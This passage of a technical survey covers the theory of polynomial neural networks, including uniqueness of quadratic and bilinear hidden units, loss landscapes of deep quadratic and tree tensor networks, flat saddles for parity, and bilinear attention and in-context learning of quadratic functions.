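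Eigenvectors would not reveal these units, because the eigenvectors of one matrix are always perpendicular and hidden weight vectors usually are not. Here the hidden weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie at 0 and 45 degrees, while the leading eigenvectors of the first and second outputs lie at 31.7 and 38.0 degrees. Comparing the outputs does work, since subtracting the first from the second gives v².

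Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, treat this kind of network as a running example and prove a general condition. For squared units, with d inputs, m ≥ 2 hidden units and C outputs, almost all weights are unique up to order and scale if

2m − min(C, m) ≤ 2(min(m, d) − 1).

If the hidden layer is no wider than the input, this reduces to C ≥ 2, so two outputs are enough. If the hidden layer is wider than the input and there are as many outputs as inputs, the condition becomes m ≤ 1.5d − 1. Adding biases doesn't change this limit.

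For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the results are as follows:

| Hidden squared units | Are the hidden weights unique? |
|---|---|
| 2 to 767 | yes, for almost all weights |
| 768 to 65,728 | not settled by the condition or by counting parameters |
| more than 65,728 | no, because the weights outnumber the free entries of the matrices |

A typical transformer width of 2,048 falls in the middle row. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Usevich and colleagues say that stronger theorems on tensors would improve it. They state an improvement, up to about d²/2 hidden units, for networks whose layers keep widening after their narrowest point. A transformer MLP narrows again after its hidden layer, so that result doesn't cover it. With four times as many hidden units as inputs, counting parameters rules out uniqueness only if there are fewer than 15 inputs, so it doesn't rule out uniqueness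 at a width of 2,048.

Where the condition holds, standard algorithms recover the hidden weights from the function in polynomial time, even though tensor problems are hard in general. An analyst of a trained model already has its weights, but uniqueness still matters for interpretability because any other network of the same width that computes the same function must have the same hidden units. Uniqueness does not make the units meaningful, since those of a layer with random weights are just as unique. It also does not guarantee that two training runs have the same units if their functions are only similar.

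### Spare units and bilinear units

A uniqueness result for almost all weights may not cover the weights that training finds. Usevich and colleagues show that the weights are never unique if two hidden units have parallel weight vectors or if one has no effect on any output. They also prove that adding a single unit to a layer gives its function infinitely many representations. So if a trained layer has more units than its function needs, the function does not uniquely determine its hidden units.

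This conflicts with the landscape guarantee, which depends on spare units. For 512 inputs and outputs, Venturi and colleagues' guarantee begins at 131,328 units, twice the width at which uniqueness becomes impossible. The same parameter count shows that a layer of squared units with at least two inputs never has both properties. Weight decay could help by removing spare units after they have made training easier, but the penalty is not convex, so no theorem here guarantees that training would remove them.

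The condition also doesn't cover bilinear units with different l and r. Rewriting each one as two squares doesn't help, because the two squares always have opposite output weights, and weights with this pattern are among the exceptions to the theorem. A function can even have more representations with bilinear units than with squared units. For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and the outputs x₁² − x₃² and x₂² − x₃². Each output is a product, so a single bilinear unit can compute it. The difference between the outputs, x₁² − x₂², is also a product. The layer could use any two of these three products, so three different pairs of hidden units give the same function. A network of three squared units can represent this function in only one way.

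With more inputs, this ambiguity can disappear. Suppose two outputs are independent combinations of two bilinear units whose four weight vectors l₁, r₁, l₂ and r₂ are linearly independent. Any combination that includes both products has a matrix of rank four, so it is not itself a product, and the two units are therefore unique. If the units share a vector, say l₁ = l₂, every combination is a product, and a continuous family of unit pairs gives the same outputs. These works leave open whether trained bilinear layers with thousands of units are unique, although the parameter count doesn't rule out uniqueness at typical widths.

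### Identifiability in deeper networks

For networks with several layers of squared units, Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker property, finite identifiability: for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many others compute the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling. They show that a network is finitely identifiable if each pair of consecutive weight matrices is, when treated as a separate network with one hidden layer. The number of inputs to that separate network is the smallest width of any layer before its hidden layer, including the original input. In particular, a network is finitely identifiable if its layers never get wider and it has at least two outputs.

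They conjecture that under these conditions the weights are unique for almost all choices. Uniqueness in each layer does not guarantee this for every choice, though. In their example with two inputs, the outputs are (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network first computes x₁² and x₂², then squares their sum and difference. Another first computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². From these it obtains x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output. The two networks agree on every input, but an analyst would describe different intermediate steps for each.

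The theorem does not directly apply to the MLPs of a transformer, even without attention and residual connections. The signal passes through a narrower vector between the hidden layers of two successive MLPs. If that vector has 512 entries and each hidden layer has 2,048 units, the combined weight matrix between the hidden layers is 2,048 by 2,048 but has rank at most 512. The theorem holds for "almost all weights", and these low-rank matrices are in the set it excludes.

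## Stacked multiplicative layers

The predictions of a single quadratic or bilinear layer are linear in its interaction matrices, so a loss that is convex in the predictions is also convex in those matrices. Adding a second multiplicative layer removes both the linearity and the convexity.

### Degree doubles with every layer

Let the first layer compute hᵢ = xᵀSᵢx, and let the second compute hᵀBh, where B is another symmetric matrix. The output is

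f(x) = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ (xᵀSᵢx)(xᵀSⱼx),

a polynomial of degree four. A third layer would raise the degree to eight, and L layers give degree 2^L. For 12 layers, that is 4,096.

With the first layer fixed, the loss is still convex in B. But the predictions are quadratic in the first layer's matrices Sᵢ, and the loss is no longer convex in those matrices, even with B fixed. The smallest example has one input x, a single number s for S₁, and B = 1, so the network computes s²x⁴. On one data point with input 1 and label 1, the loss is (1 − s²)². This is the same curve with two minima that a hidden weight w produced in a single layer, except that s is an interaction matrix.

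The loss remains convex in the polynomial's coefficients, but there are too many coefficients for this to be useful. With 512 inputs, a quadratic function has 131,328 coefficients, one of degree four has about 2.9 billion, and one of degree eight has about 10¹⁷. A stack of ordinary width has a few million weights per layer, so it can represent only a low-dimensional, curved subset of these polynomials.

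### Adding width until the problem is convex again

Kazemipour and colleagues extend their landscape results to deep quadratic networks by adding a trainable linear layer after each squaring layer and a penalty for each layer. The linear layers let the interaction matrices have eigenvalues of both signs. The penalty pushes each layer's interaction matrices, flattened into vectors, to be orthonormal. They state that with squared loss, a strong enough penalty and sufficient width, every critical point either is a global minimum or has a direction of downward curvature, whatever the data.

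The proof works by induction. A two-layer network is a quadratic function of the products xᵢxⱼ. If the first layer outputs enough independent combinations of these products, the second layer can be treated as a single quadratic layer with more inputs. For a network with d inputs, the theorem therefore requires the first layer to have d² outputs if there are two layers and d⁴ if there are three. With 512 inputs, that means 262,144 outputs for two layers and about 69 billion for three.

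Kazemipour and colleagues call this growth prohibitive for real applications. They also note that training such a wide network is equivalent to linear regression on all products of 2^L inputs, so the guarantee applies only where depth no longer restricts which polynomials the network can represent. The printed proof needs a correction because it requires d² linearly independent symmetric d × d matrices, but the space of such matrices has only d(d+1)/2 dimensions.

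They trained two-layer networks on artificial data with 9 inputs and on pairs of handwritten digits with 11 inputs. In both cases, training reached the global minimum with far fewer intermediate outputs than the 81 and 121 in the theorem. They also report reaching it without any penalty. The theory does not explain either observation.

### Trees in which each input enters once

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the connections between layers instead of making the layers wider. It studies tree tensor networks, which compose trainable multilinear maps along a tree. A multilinear map takes several input vectors and is linear in each when the others are fixed.

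A small logical formula shows how such a network computes:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄).

Write the value 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the value 1 as (0, 1). For input vectors p = (p₀, p₁) and q = (q₀, q₁), the two gates become

AND(p, q) = (p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ + p₁q₀, p₁q₁)

OR(p, q) = (p₀q₀, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ + p₁q₁).

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first AND gives (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). The OR then gives (0, 1), so the formula is true.

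Each gate is a node of the tree, and each connection between two nodes is a bond. The bond dimension, here 2, is the length of the vector that passes along the bond. A node with two such inputs and one such output holds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 trainable numbers, and training has to find values that make it act as the right gate. Any formula that uses each variable once fits into such a tree. For 16 variables, 15 nodes and 120 weights are enough, while the full table of inputs and outputs has 131,072 entries.

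If every node has only one input, the tree is a chain of matrices, which is a deep linear network. Other researchers had already proved that such networks have no bad local minima under squared loss. Furman and colleagues ask how much of this result still holds once the model can compute logical formulas.

### Three landscape theorems

The loss is the average squared error over all entries of the target table. The target must be realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Furman and colleagues then prove the following:

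- Every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum, with zero loss. A point is minimum-norm if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares.
- From any point that is not optimal, a continuous path leads to a strictly lower loss without ever going up.
- Every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient. At some bond, one of the two neighbouring nodes uses fewer directions than the bond dimension allows.

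The researchers checked the first and third theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI models wrote the formal proofs, and the researchers confirmed that the formal statements matched the ones in the paper. In the process, they found and closed one gap, for a target that is zero everywhere. They left out the theorem about escape paths because it relies on results from algebraic geometry that they chose not to formalize.

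These theorems only require bonds large enough to represent the target, whereas the guarantees for one-output quadratic networks require at least as many hidden units as inputs. The second theorem is slightly weaker than a guarantee of no spurious valleys, because its path reaches a lower loss but not necessarily the global minimum.

The third resembles Arjevani and colleagues' rank test for a single layer and is also inconclusive when the weights have low rank.

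### What the minimum-norm condition does

Suppose two neighbouring nodes are single numbers a and b, and the output is their product. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) both give 4, but their sums of squares are 17 and 8. For a given product, the norm is smallest when a² = b². For larger nodes, the weights on the two sides of each bond must have the same lengths and overlaps along the bond's directions. Furman and colleagues prove that the overall norm is at its minimum exactly when every bond is balanced in this way, so the condition can be checked one bond at a time.

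Gradient flow preserves this property through the same kind of conservation law that can stop output weights from changing sign in a quadratic network. Here a² and b² always change at the same rate, so a² − b² is constant and stays at zero if it starts there. The general proof applies the same idea to the matrices at each bond and holds for any smooth loss that depends only on the function the network computes.

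An ordinary random initialization is not exactly balanced, although one with small weights is close. Weight decay makes any imbalance shrink exponentially during training. But the theorem on local minima applies to the loss without weight decay, and adding the penalty can create a bad local minimum at the origin, as it does in a single layer.

The condition matters because it keeps unused capacity available. If a direction of a bond contributes nothing to the output, a minimum-norm network has zero weights there on both sides, since any other weights would increase the norm without changing the output. Suppose the shared bonds in a connected group of N nodes all have such a direction, and each node is moved by t along it. Changing only some of the nodes has no effect, because their unchanged neighbours multiply the change by zero. Changing all of them adds t^N times a term that does not depend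 on t, and Furman and colleagues show how to choose that term so that the loss falls. For N = 2, this is essentially the argument for an idle hidden unit, whose effect grows as ε².

Stray weights can block this route. In the counterexample, three outer nodes feed a central one, and the target is an array with three ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network has learned two of the ones. To produce the third, all three outer nodes must begin to respond to their third input value, which lowers the loss in proportion to the product of three small changes. But six stray weights in the central node turn each change into unwanted outputs, which raise the loss in proportion to the square of that change. When the changes are small, the increase outweighs the reduction, so the network is at a bad local minimum.

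The stray weights have no effect on the output at this point. Deleting them reduces the sum of squares from 14 to 8 and leaves the loss at ½. Four weights can then grow together from 0 to t, which changes the loss to ½(1 − t⁴)².

### Parity and flat saddles

This last formula also shows why a loss landscape without traps can be hard to optimize. At t = 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 0.0001.

Tree tensor networks can represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of chosen inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A tree of exclusive-or gates computes it. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages over the data carry very little information about which inputs the target uses. Furman and colleagues rely on a 1998 theorem by Michael Kearns, which shows that no method restricted to polynomially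 many such averages, each with limited precision, can learn an unknown parity. Gradient descent on the full dataset, as usually modelled, is such a method. Later work extends the result to small batches, with limits on batch size and gradient precision.

The theorem requires the restriction to averages, because Gaussian elimination can quickly find the chosen inputs from individual noiseless examples. Standard neural networks can also represent parity, and the theorem applies to them too.

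The AND/OR formula provides a much stronger signal for gradient descent than parity does. If x₁ is 0, the formula is true for 25 percent of the settings of the other inputs. If x₁ is 1, it is true for 62.5 percent. A network can therefore start by learning the effect of a single input. For parity on 16 inputs, both answers are still equally likely even when 15 of the inputs are known.

Bad local minima cannot explain why parity is hard for a balanced network, so Furman and colleagues suggest that saddle points do. They examine the parity of all n inputs on a balanced binary tree, at the point where every weight is ½ and the network assigns ½ to both possible answers, whatever the input. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, which means that within a small distance r, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For n = 16, the exponent is 9 because all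 eight nodes that read inputs, and the output node, must change before the output has any correlation with the answer.

They conjecture that the order is n − 2, which would make the exponent 15 for 16 inputs. Numerical checks with 4 and 8 inputs agree with the conjecture. The exponent cannot be higher than 15, because the loss falls in proportion to t¹⁵ when all 15 nodes move together. On one simple path of this kind, every weight moves in a straight line from ½ to its value in an XOR gate. After a fraction s of the distance, the loss is (1 − s¹⁵)² times its value at the saddle.

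| Fraction of the way to the solution | Reduction in loss, n = 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000000000002% |
| 0.5 | 0.006% |
| 0.8 | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 | 100% |

The loss curve would still look flat halfway to a perfect solution. Close to the saddle, gradient flow moves along this line at a speed proportional to s¹⁴, so the escape time is proportional to s⁻¹³. Halving the starting distance from the saddle makes the escape time 8,192 times longer, whereas at a saddle with downward curvature it only adds a fixed amount of time.

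It is still unknown whether this explains why parity is hard. By the theorem about averages, some parity in the class must be hard, but it need not be the parity of all inputs. Furman and colleagues also do not prove that training from a random start comes close to this saddle. They add that flatness alone may not stop noisy training, because the noise might move the weights out of the saddle by chance.

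### Real stacks copy their inputs

In a tree, each input enters once and each node has its own weights. A bilinear layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx) multiplies two functions of the same x, so each input enters even a single layer twice. Furman and colleagues describe bilinear networks as tree tensor networks with an added copying operation and leave extending their theorems to future work.

A stack of L bilinear layers, written out as a tree, has 2^L copies of the input and 2^(L−1) copies of the first layer's tensor. With 12 layers, that is 4,096 copies of the input and 2,048 of the tensor. All copies of a tensor must have the same weights, so changing one weight in the first layer changes all 2,048 copies at once. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, create further copies.

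Copying can bring back bad minima even when the other conditions hold. For example, let two inputs independently take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the target be x₁². A single bilinear unit can compute this exactly, but it can also end up computing ⅔x₂², with an average squared error of 10/27, or about 0.37. This partly fits the target because x₁² and x₂² have the same positive average. Turning both input weight vectors towards x₁ by a small amount ε lowers the squared error by about 0.49ε² through a better fit, but adds about 0.79ε² by creating an unwanted x₁x₂ term. No other small change helps, so this is a bad local minimum. It can also be a minimum-norm point, since the unit's three weight vectors can have equal length.

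If the two factors received independent copies of the inputs, the model would be a tree and the theorem would rule out this bad local minimum. When the factors share the same inputs, a second hidden unit, which a tree would not need, removes the minimum, because a one-output bilinear layer with at least as many units as inputs has no bad local minima.

*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar traps in networks whose units compute fourth powers, which amounts to squaring twice. The teacher computes ½x₁⁴ + ½x₃⁴, and the student has the same architecture. They prove that in suitably constructed cases, training can encounter a bad strict local minimum or a saddle where the loss first decreases at fourth order.

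Furman and colleagues list four conditions whose removal can bring back bad critical points. Training a bilinear language model does not satisfy any of them exactly:

- **Minimum norm.** The network with six stray weights is a counterexample without it. Ordinary random starts are unbalanced, and Adam does not follow gradient flow.
- **A realizable target.** If every bond has dimension one, the network has to approximate the target by a product of vectors, and with three or more vectors this problem can have bad local minima. No language model reproduces the distribution of text exactly.
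- **Squared loss.** Even deep linear networks can have bad critical points with other losses if a middle layer is narrow. Language models train on cross-entropy.
- **A tree.** Tensor networks that form a ring can have bad local minima, even with much more capacity than the target needs. Copying also breaks the tree structure.

Furman and colleagues suspect that several of these conditions could be weakened considerably. The counterexamples show that the theorems fail without further assumptions, but they don't show that training typically reaches such minima.

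### Deep targets that training can learn

Some layered targets are easier to learn than their degree suggests. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang and Nichani (2023) consider targets that apply a one-variable polynomial of degree q to a hidden polynomial of d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. When the hidden polynomial is quadratic, they prove that a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about d² examples for a large class of such targets. This is about as many as it would need to learn a general quadratic function directly, although the target has degree 2q. Kernel methods need about d^(2q). The result concerns three-layer networks in general, not specifically those with quadratic activations.

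*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the main positive result for deep quadratic networks. The targets are also deep quadratic networks, whose outputs sum contributions from every layer. The paper proves that a variant of stochastic gradient descent that trains all the layers together learns these targets using a number of examples and steps polynomial in d. For any kernel method, the exponent of d has to grow in proportion to 2^L.

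The key is that the network learns one quadratic step at a time, but early steps need later correction. Their example is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The lower layers should learn the first two terms and pass them on. If they train alone, however, they fit the whole target as closely as a degree-four polynomial can, which might give something like (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. The feature containing x₁² now wrongly includes x₃. Once a higher layer also trains, it learns the small last term, and the lower layers no longer gain anything from including x₃. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the error in the lower features shrinks as higher layers learn more of the target.

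An analyst who read the lower layers too early in training would therefore find a feature that later disappears. The theorem guarantees each layer's features only up to a rotation, so individual units need not match the target's even after training.

The conditions are demanding. Each layer's contribution to the target must be much smaller than the previous one's, the target's weight matrices must be well conditioned, and the network must have skip connections. The depth must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs, and the target's layers must narrow to roughly d^(1/2^ℓ) units at layer ℓ. With 65,536 inputs, that leaves about 16 units in the second layer, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth, whereas a transformer has the same width in every layer. The learner also needs far more units than the target, and its training must include penalties that keep its wide layers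 consistent with narrow copies of them.

Tang and colleagues recover the weights themselves, using an algorithm that chooses inputs and queries the target network for the outputs rather than training. For a network of depth L with units that compute k-th powers, the number of queries is a power of d whose exponent grows roughly as L², while fitting the full polynomial would need an exponent of k^(L−1). The method requires nonnegative weights above the first layer and an even k of at least four. It excludes squares because the last hidden layer would then compute an ordinary quadratic form, which does not determine its hidden units.

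## Attention and bilinear transformers

The layers discussed so far process one vector at a time, whereas attention multiplies vectors from different positions in a text by each other.

### Attention as a polynomial

Let x₁, …, x_T be the vectors at the T positions of a text. An attention head computes a score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) for each pair of positions, using a trainable query matrix Q and key matrix K. Standard attention then applies softmax, which turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the average of the vectors Vxⱼ with these weights, where V is the value matrix. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly:

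yᵢ = Σⱼ (Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) Vxⱼ.

Each term contains xᵢ once and xⱼ twice, so the output is a polynomial of degree three. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use bilinear attention, which computes two sets of scores with separate weights and multiplies them entry by entry:

yᵢ = Σⱼ (Q₁xᵢ · K₁xⱼ)(Q₂xᵢ · K₂xⱼ) Vxⱼ.

Each score has degree two and the value vector adds one more, which makes five.

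For example, suppose the first position holds the number 2, the second holds 3, and every weight is 1. At the second position, linear attention outputs 6·2 + 9·3 = 39, and bilinear attention outputs 6²·2 + 9²·3 = 315. Doubling the inputs multiplies the first output by 8 and the second by 32. Softmax attention outputs about 2.95, which must lie between 2 and 3 because softmax attention always averages the values. Polynomial attention has no such limit, so it needs some other way to keep activations from growing.

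The product of two query-key dot products equals a single dot product between two longer vectors, one containing all products of an entry from each query and the other all products of an entry from each key. Bilinear attention is therefore linear attention with h² features, where h is the length of a query vector. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) uses this identity to compute bilinear attention in time proportional to the length of the text, T, instead of its square. The method saves time once T exceeds h², or 16,384 for h = 128. Beyond that length, the T × T table of attention weights cannot have full rank, because its rank is at most h², while softmax can still produce a table of full rank.

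A bilinear attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP computes a polynomial of degree 10 in its input. Twelve such blocks stacked together have degree 10¹², compared with 4,096 for twelve bilinear MLPs without attention.

### Bilinear MLPs alone, or polynomials throughout

A transformer with bilinear MLPs can still have softmax attention, as in Sharkey's one-layer example. Its MLPs have exact interaction matrices, but the full model is not a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that non-polynomial parts prevent exact calculations from the weights, particularly for mechanisms that span several layers. Results about fully polynomial transformers therefore don't automatically apply to those with softmax attention, or vice versa.

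Riggs trained language models of about 500 million parameters with all four combinations of bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs and bilinear or softmax attention. Only the combination of bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention is close to polynomial throughout, and Riggs acknowledges that its normalization of queries and keys is an exception. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is closer to polynomial. It has two bilinear attention layers and no MLPs, and its only normalization divides the final vectors of a sequence by a single number, computed from the vector at the first position.

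Normalization inside the network affects a single bilinear layer less than it affects the whole model. RMSNorm, a common form, divides each vector x by s, the root mean square of its entries. A bilinear layer without biases then outputs D(Lx ⊙ Rx)/s², so its interaction matrices still describe it, up to a factor that varies with token position. But the residual connection adds the original x without dividing it by s². The balance between the linear and quadratic parts therefore depends on the norm of x as well as on the weights.

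### One attention head as a matrix to estimate

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of weight decay from quadratic networks to one attention head. Its model ties the query and key weights to the same matrix W and fixes the value matrix to the identity. The score between positions a and b is then xₐᵀSx_b up to scaling, where S = WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. The model also subtracts the average score.

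A quadratic network computes xᵀSx for a single vector. The attention score reduces to the same kind of measurement, because

xₐᵀSx_b = ¼(xₐ + x_b)ᵀS(xₐ + x_b) − ¼(xₐ − x_b)ᵀS(xₐ − x_b).

Training the head therefore means estimating S from many linear measurements passed through a softmax. Weight decay on W again penalizes the nuclear norm of S.

The labels come from another head of the same form with matrix S*, with possible noise in its scores, and the tokens are independent Gaussian vectors of dimension d. As d grows, the number of sequences n grows as d², while the length T of each sequence stays fixed. In this limit, the learned matrix has the same eigenvalue distribution as

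η(S* + δZ − εI)₊.

As before, δ is the strength of the noise due to limited data, and ε is the threshold due to weight decay. The new factor η rescales the surviving eigenvalues. All three numbers come from a minimization over six variables, which also gives the training and test errors.

Without label noise and with very weak weight decay, the number of sequences of T tokens an attention head needs for perfect recovery is the number of examples a quadratic network would need, divided by T(T+1)/2 − 1. This divisor is the number of measurements each sequence provides, because a head that fits the training data perfectly must match all the target's attention weights. Each sequence has T(T+1)/2 distinct scores, since S is symmetric, but one measurement is lost because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. In the earlier example with rank 60 and 300 inputs, the quadratic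 network needed 23,000 examples. An attention head would need about 11,500 sequences of two tokens, or 2,600 of four.

Other predictions carry over from quadratic networks. Once W has enough columns to represent the learned matrix, adding more makes no difference. For targets of low enough rank, training W works better than training the entries of S directly with a penalty on their squares.

For targets whose i-th eigenvalue is √d · i^(−γ), more data again lift more eigenvalues out of a block of small ones caused by noise. With γ = 0.75, label noise and weak weight decay, the error above its floor falls approximately as n^(−1/3) over one range of n. With stronger weight decay, it falls as n^(−2/3) over some range. The steeper curve does not necessarily reach a lower error, because it starts from a larger one. A measured scaling exponent therefore depends on the weight decay as well as the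 task.

### How far the attention theory has been tested

Boncoraglio and colleagues call their main results claims because they only sketch the proof. Softmax makes the loss non-convex in S, so the claims also require a stability condition, which held numerically in every case they plotted. The scaling laws depend on a further conjecture that the formulas remain valid when n does not grow exactly as d².

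In simulations with two-token sequences and 100 to 400 dimensions, the Adam optimizer reached errors and spectra close to the predictions. This is useful evidence because Adam does not follow gradient flow, and the theory does not guarantee that it finds the global minimum. However, the simulations used the same Gaussian tokens and the same kind of target as the theory. The comparison with real transformers is only qualitative. Their attention weights also show a block of small singular values with outliers, but other mechanisms could produce that pattern.

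The paper lists three main simplifications besides the high-dimensional limit: isotropic data (all directions equally likely), tied weights and a single head. Tying the weights is restrictive for language because it makes the score from position a to position b equal to the score from b to a. For example, the score from a pronoun to a name can't be high unless the score from the name to the pronoun is equally high. Boncoraglio and colleagues do not expect untied weights to behave very differently, but they do not analyse them.

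The problem is solvable because the loss depends on the weights only through one matrix of scores. Attention doesn't have to be polynomial, since the theory already handles softmax. The general form of the claims should therefore also cover attention that squares a single set of scores. It doesn't cover bilinear attention, which multiplies scores from two different matrices.

### Learning a quadratic function from a prompt

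In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Theorists usually study it with regression, where the prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = f(xᵢ), followed by a query x_q, and the model has to predict f(x_q).

If f is linear, one layer of linear attention can output

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀΓx_q,

where Γ is a matrix determined by its weights. This is also the result of one step of gradient descent. Starting from a linear predictor with zero weights, the first step on the squared error gives weights proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and Γ takes the place of the step size.

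*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, by Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, studies the case where f is quadratic. It first proves that linear attention alone cannot beat the best linear predictor, however many layers it has. L layers compute a polynomial of degree 3^L, but the query never acts as a key in their model, so the prediction stays linear in the query, plus a constant, at every depth.

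Adding a bilinear layer before the attention layer removes this limit. The construction works in two steps:

1. The bilinear layer replaces each input with a list of all the quadratic features: the constant 1, the d inputs, the products xᵢxⱼ, and xᵢ² − 1 for each input. One bilinear unit can compute the last of these as (xᵢ − 1)(xᵢ + 1), because the prompt includes a row of ones.
2. Every quadratic function is linear in these features, so the attention layer can take one gradient step on them, as it would for a linear f.

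The list has 1 + d + d(d+1)/2 = C(d+2, 2) entries, which is 231 for d = 20, and the model's vectors must be long enough to hold it. This number is the dimension of the space of quadratic functions of d variables. It also sets the width in Venturi and colleagues' landscape guarantee for networks with many outputs.

No other feed-forward layer can reduce this size in a single block. The attention layer's prediction is linear in the features of the query, so the model can't predict the part of f that comes from a missing independent feature. Sun and colleagues prove that each missing feature adds at least 1 to the average squared error when f has independent random coefficients of variance 1. A single block with vectors of length 512 could therefore handle quadratic functions of at most 30 variables.

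The printed error formula for the construction gives 241/n for d = 20, which is too low. It implies an error of 2.4 with 100 examples, less than 1 percent of the error of 271 from always predicting zero, but 100 examples cannot determine 231 independent coefficients. A direct calculation, with Γ set to the inverse covariance of the features, gives about 86,000/n. The error still falls as 1/n, but one gradient step needs about 3,200 examples to reduce it to a tenth of the error from always predicting zero.

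### Deeper models and experiments

Sun and colleagues construct a deep bilinear transformer that divides the products of inputs among several blocks and uses vectors of length 2d + 1, or 41 for d = 20. Each block computes only the constant, the inputs and the products of all inputs with one chosen input, then takes a gradient step on those features. For d = 20, twenty blocks cover all the products once, and further blocks repeat the cycle. A similar construction handles higher-degree polynomials by using later bilinear layers to multiply features from earlier ones.

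In small experiments, the researchers trained models on quadratic functions of three and four variables, using vectors of length 12 and training prompts of 200 examples. Bilinear models had much lower errors than a six-layer linear transformer, and deeper bilinear models did better. With four variables there are 15 features, too many for a single block to hold in a vector of length 12, but the deep models still learned the task.

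Another experiment used ten-layer models and cubic functions of four variables. When the researchers forced every bilinear layer to read only the original inputs, the models still learned the quadratic terms but could no longer learn the cubic ones effectively. This supports the idea that later layers build on products from earlier layers. But the experiment compares losses, so it does not establish that the trained weights match the construction.

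### Existence, optimality and training

Three statements are easy to confuse: that suitable weights exist, that the weights with the lowest loss have a certain form, and that training reaches them.

The constructions above are existence proofs. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives another existence proof for polynomial regression, and *Test-Time Forecasting* (2026) derives a block of linear attention and a gated linear unit as an optimization step. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) goes beyond existence by proving that a transformer with the lowest training loss predicts at the best possible rate, but it does not analyze training dynamics.

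Sun and colleagues also prove an optimality result for a two-stage procedure that finds the best bilinear layer for fixed attention weights, then the best attention weights for that layer. For long enough prompts, the resulting model contains all the quadratic features, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, and approximates least-squares regression on them. But the proof assumes that each stage reaches its global minimum. Because of the change of coordinates, individual hidden units need not correspond to single products.

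### What training finds in linear attention

Most theorems about training concern in-context linear regression, where the outcome depends on which weights are trainable. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, merge the query and key matrices and fix the value matrix to the identity. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights, and with weight decay the problem becomes ridge regression. Gradient flow approaches the solution exponentially along each eigenvector of the data matrix, at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue.

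For inputs of dimension D, the main block of weights has D² entries. With fewer than D² training prompts, some directions in weight space don't affect the training error, and only weight decay changes the weights along them. At about D² prompts, many eigenvalues are close to zero, so the weights change very slowly in many directions. There are no bad local minima, but only because this simplification, which merges the query and key matrices, removes the products of weights that make ordinary attention hard to analyse. Merging also changes what the model learns from limited data. In simulations with fewer than D² prompts, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found that separate matrices generalized better than a merged one. With more prompts, both approached the same solution.

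*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares merged and separate key and query matrices when the value weights train as well. With a merged matrix, the training dynamics have two fixed points, and the model acquires in-context learning abruptly. With separate matrices, there are exponentially many fixed points, and the loss falls in steps as training passes from one saddle to the next. The output of the model with separate matrices depends on a product of value, key and query weights, just as the output of a bilinear hidden unit depends on its three weight vectors. The point where all these weights are zero is therefore a degenerate saddle.

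*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) approximates the early growth of a key vector's component u along an eigenvector of the input covariance with eigenvalue λ as du/dt = λ²u². The component becomes large after a time of about 1/(λ²u₀), where u₀ is its starting value. Halving the eigenvalue makes this take four times as long, so attention first learns the strongest directions in the data, which are not necessarily the most important ones for a task. In a special case with carefully chosen starting weights, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training only rescales fixed principal directions, so the eigenvectors reflect the data and the starting weights.

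*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that training with softmax attention approaches training with linear attention as the prompt gets longer, so a convergence proof for linear regression carries over to softmax when the prompt is long enough. For in-context reinforcement learning, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves convergence only from starting weights near the optimum.

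### Training attention together with an MLP

When attention and other layers train together from small initial weights, attention starts learning later. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, in which the other weights first approach a rank-one structure while the query and key weights stay small. The query and key weights lag because their first-order effect vanishes when all weights are zero. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes a similar delay, after which the normalized query and key matrices approach low rank. Its analysis treats the value and MLP weights as fixed during this later stage.

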